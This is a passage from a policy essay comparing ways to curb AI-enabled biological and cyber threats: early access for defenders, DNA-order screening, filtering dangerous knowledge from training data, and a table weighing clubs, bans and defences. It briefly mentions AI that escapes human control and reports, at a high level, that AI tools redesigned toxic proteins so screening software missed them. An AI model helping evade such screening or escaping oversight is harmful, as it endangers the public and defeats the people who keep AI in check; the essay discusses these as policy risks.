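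Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attacker needs not only information but also materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills, and that governments can intervene at each of these steps. The 2026 trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory gives this some support, though it tested models from mid-2025. Toner is more cautious, admitting that very fast progress could make her strategy fail. She does not offer it as protection against AI that escapes human control, and thinks controls on the largest data centres may still be useful against that danger.

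Giving defenders early access to a model is a good test of whether preparation can work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used such access to find thousands of software flaws. But the number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety, because users are protected only after they install a fix. WannaCry disrupted hospitals after Microsoft had released a fix. A better measure would be the share of vulnerable hospitals and utilities that had installed the fixes before a similar model became widely available.

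Early access also creates a small club, since somebody has to choose which defenders get it. The club's advantage will fade as open-weight models catch up, unless governments prevent that. Fixed end dates, published criteria and places for foreign defenders would make early access easier to justify. It works better for software than for biology, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers at once, while a stockpile of masks protects only the people who can get them.

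### Controlling specific materials

A narrower policy would leave general AI unrestricted and control the other things an attacker needs. One example is custom DNA, which biologists can order from commercial suppliers. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. A supplier can compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks would hinder an attacker whether or not AI supplied the plan.

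AI can also help people evade these checks. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. The researchers worked with suppliers to improve the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. An attacker who ordered 20 different designs, each with an independent 3% chance of getting through, would have a 46% chance of getting at least one through. Suppliers could reduce this risk by reporting suspicious customers to one another.

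Screening also has to cover nearly every supplier, since an attacker needs only one that does not check. Health or trade regulators could enforce it in each country, and rich states could help poorer ones pay for it. This would not give any government control over who may train AI. But if the number of dangerous materials grew, officials might have to inspect every biology laboratory in the world, which could be as intrusive as controlling AI. Material controls would also do almost nothing to stop software attacks, because those attackers don't need to order a material such as DNA.

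### Why specific AI skills are hard to restrict

Governments could also forbid developers to release models with particular dangerous skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after extensive retraining on such texts, and the filtering did little harm to its other abilities. This result is encouraging for open-weight models, but the model could still use dangerous information if somebody included it in a question, and it was far smaller than a frontier model.

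Many dangerous skills are also useful. Knowledge of how viruses evade the immune system can help a model design vaccines, and a model has to be able to find flaws in software to repair it. Removing the knowledge needed for cyberattacks might therefore leave a model unable to program well. A capable enough model might also work out the missing facts from general science.

Officials also cannot rely on tests for forbidden skills, because a test may miss a skill that users later bring out with a better prompt or additional software. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They would therefore restrict large general models and allow exceptions for narrow uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This is safer if the tests are poor, but it gives their council much more power over ordinary research.

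Limits on particular AI skills would probably work best when the skill is rare, most customers can do without it and the possible harm is extreme. Detailed help making a pandemic virus fits this description much better than help finding software flaws. A short list of restricted skills would also give officials less power than a long one, because each new item would let them block more ordinary products.

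### The alternatives compared with a club

Governments could combine these policies, for example by screening DNA orders and strengthening hospitals now while developing the means to verify a later ban.

| Policy | Effect on proliferation | Concentration of power | Who enforces it | What governments can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A club | Slows the spread to outsiders, while members continue to develop frontier AI | High, because members control the most capable AI | Member states, through chip controls, inspections and sanctions | Members can relax the rules, but outsiders may be unable to if the lead becomes permanent |
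| A universal ban | Stops new frontier models everywhere if inspectors can detect cheating | Medium under the draft treaty, because the United States and China control changes and inspections | The two superpowers, with help from other states | The council can lift the ban, but states may be unable to restore it once somebody trains a dangerous model |
| Preparing defences | Lets capabilities spread after a short delay and reduces the harm they cause | Low, except while a few defenders have early access | Legislatures, regulators, hospitals, utilities and software companies | Governments can change their defences, but nobody can recall a released model |
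| Specific restrictions | Block some routes to biological weapons but few cyberattacks | Low while the list of restrictions is short | Regulators and suppliers in nearly every country | Governments can easily change screening rules, but cannot remove a skill from copies already released |
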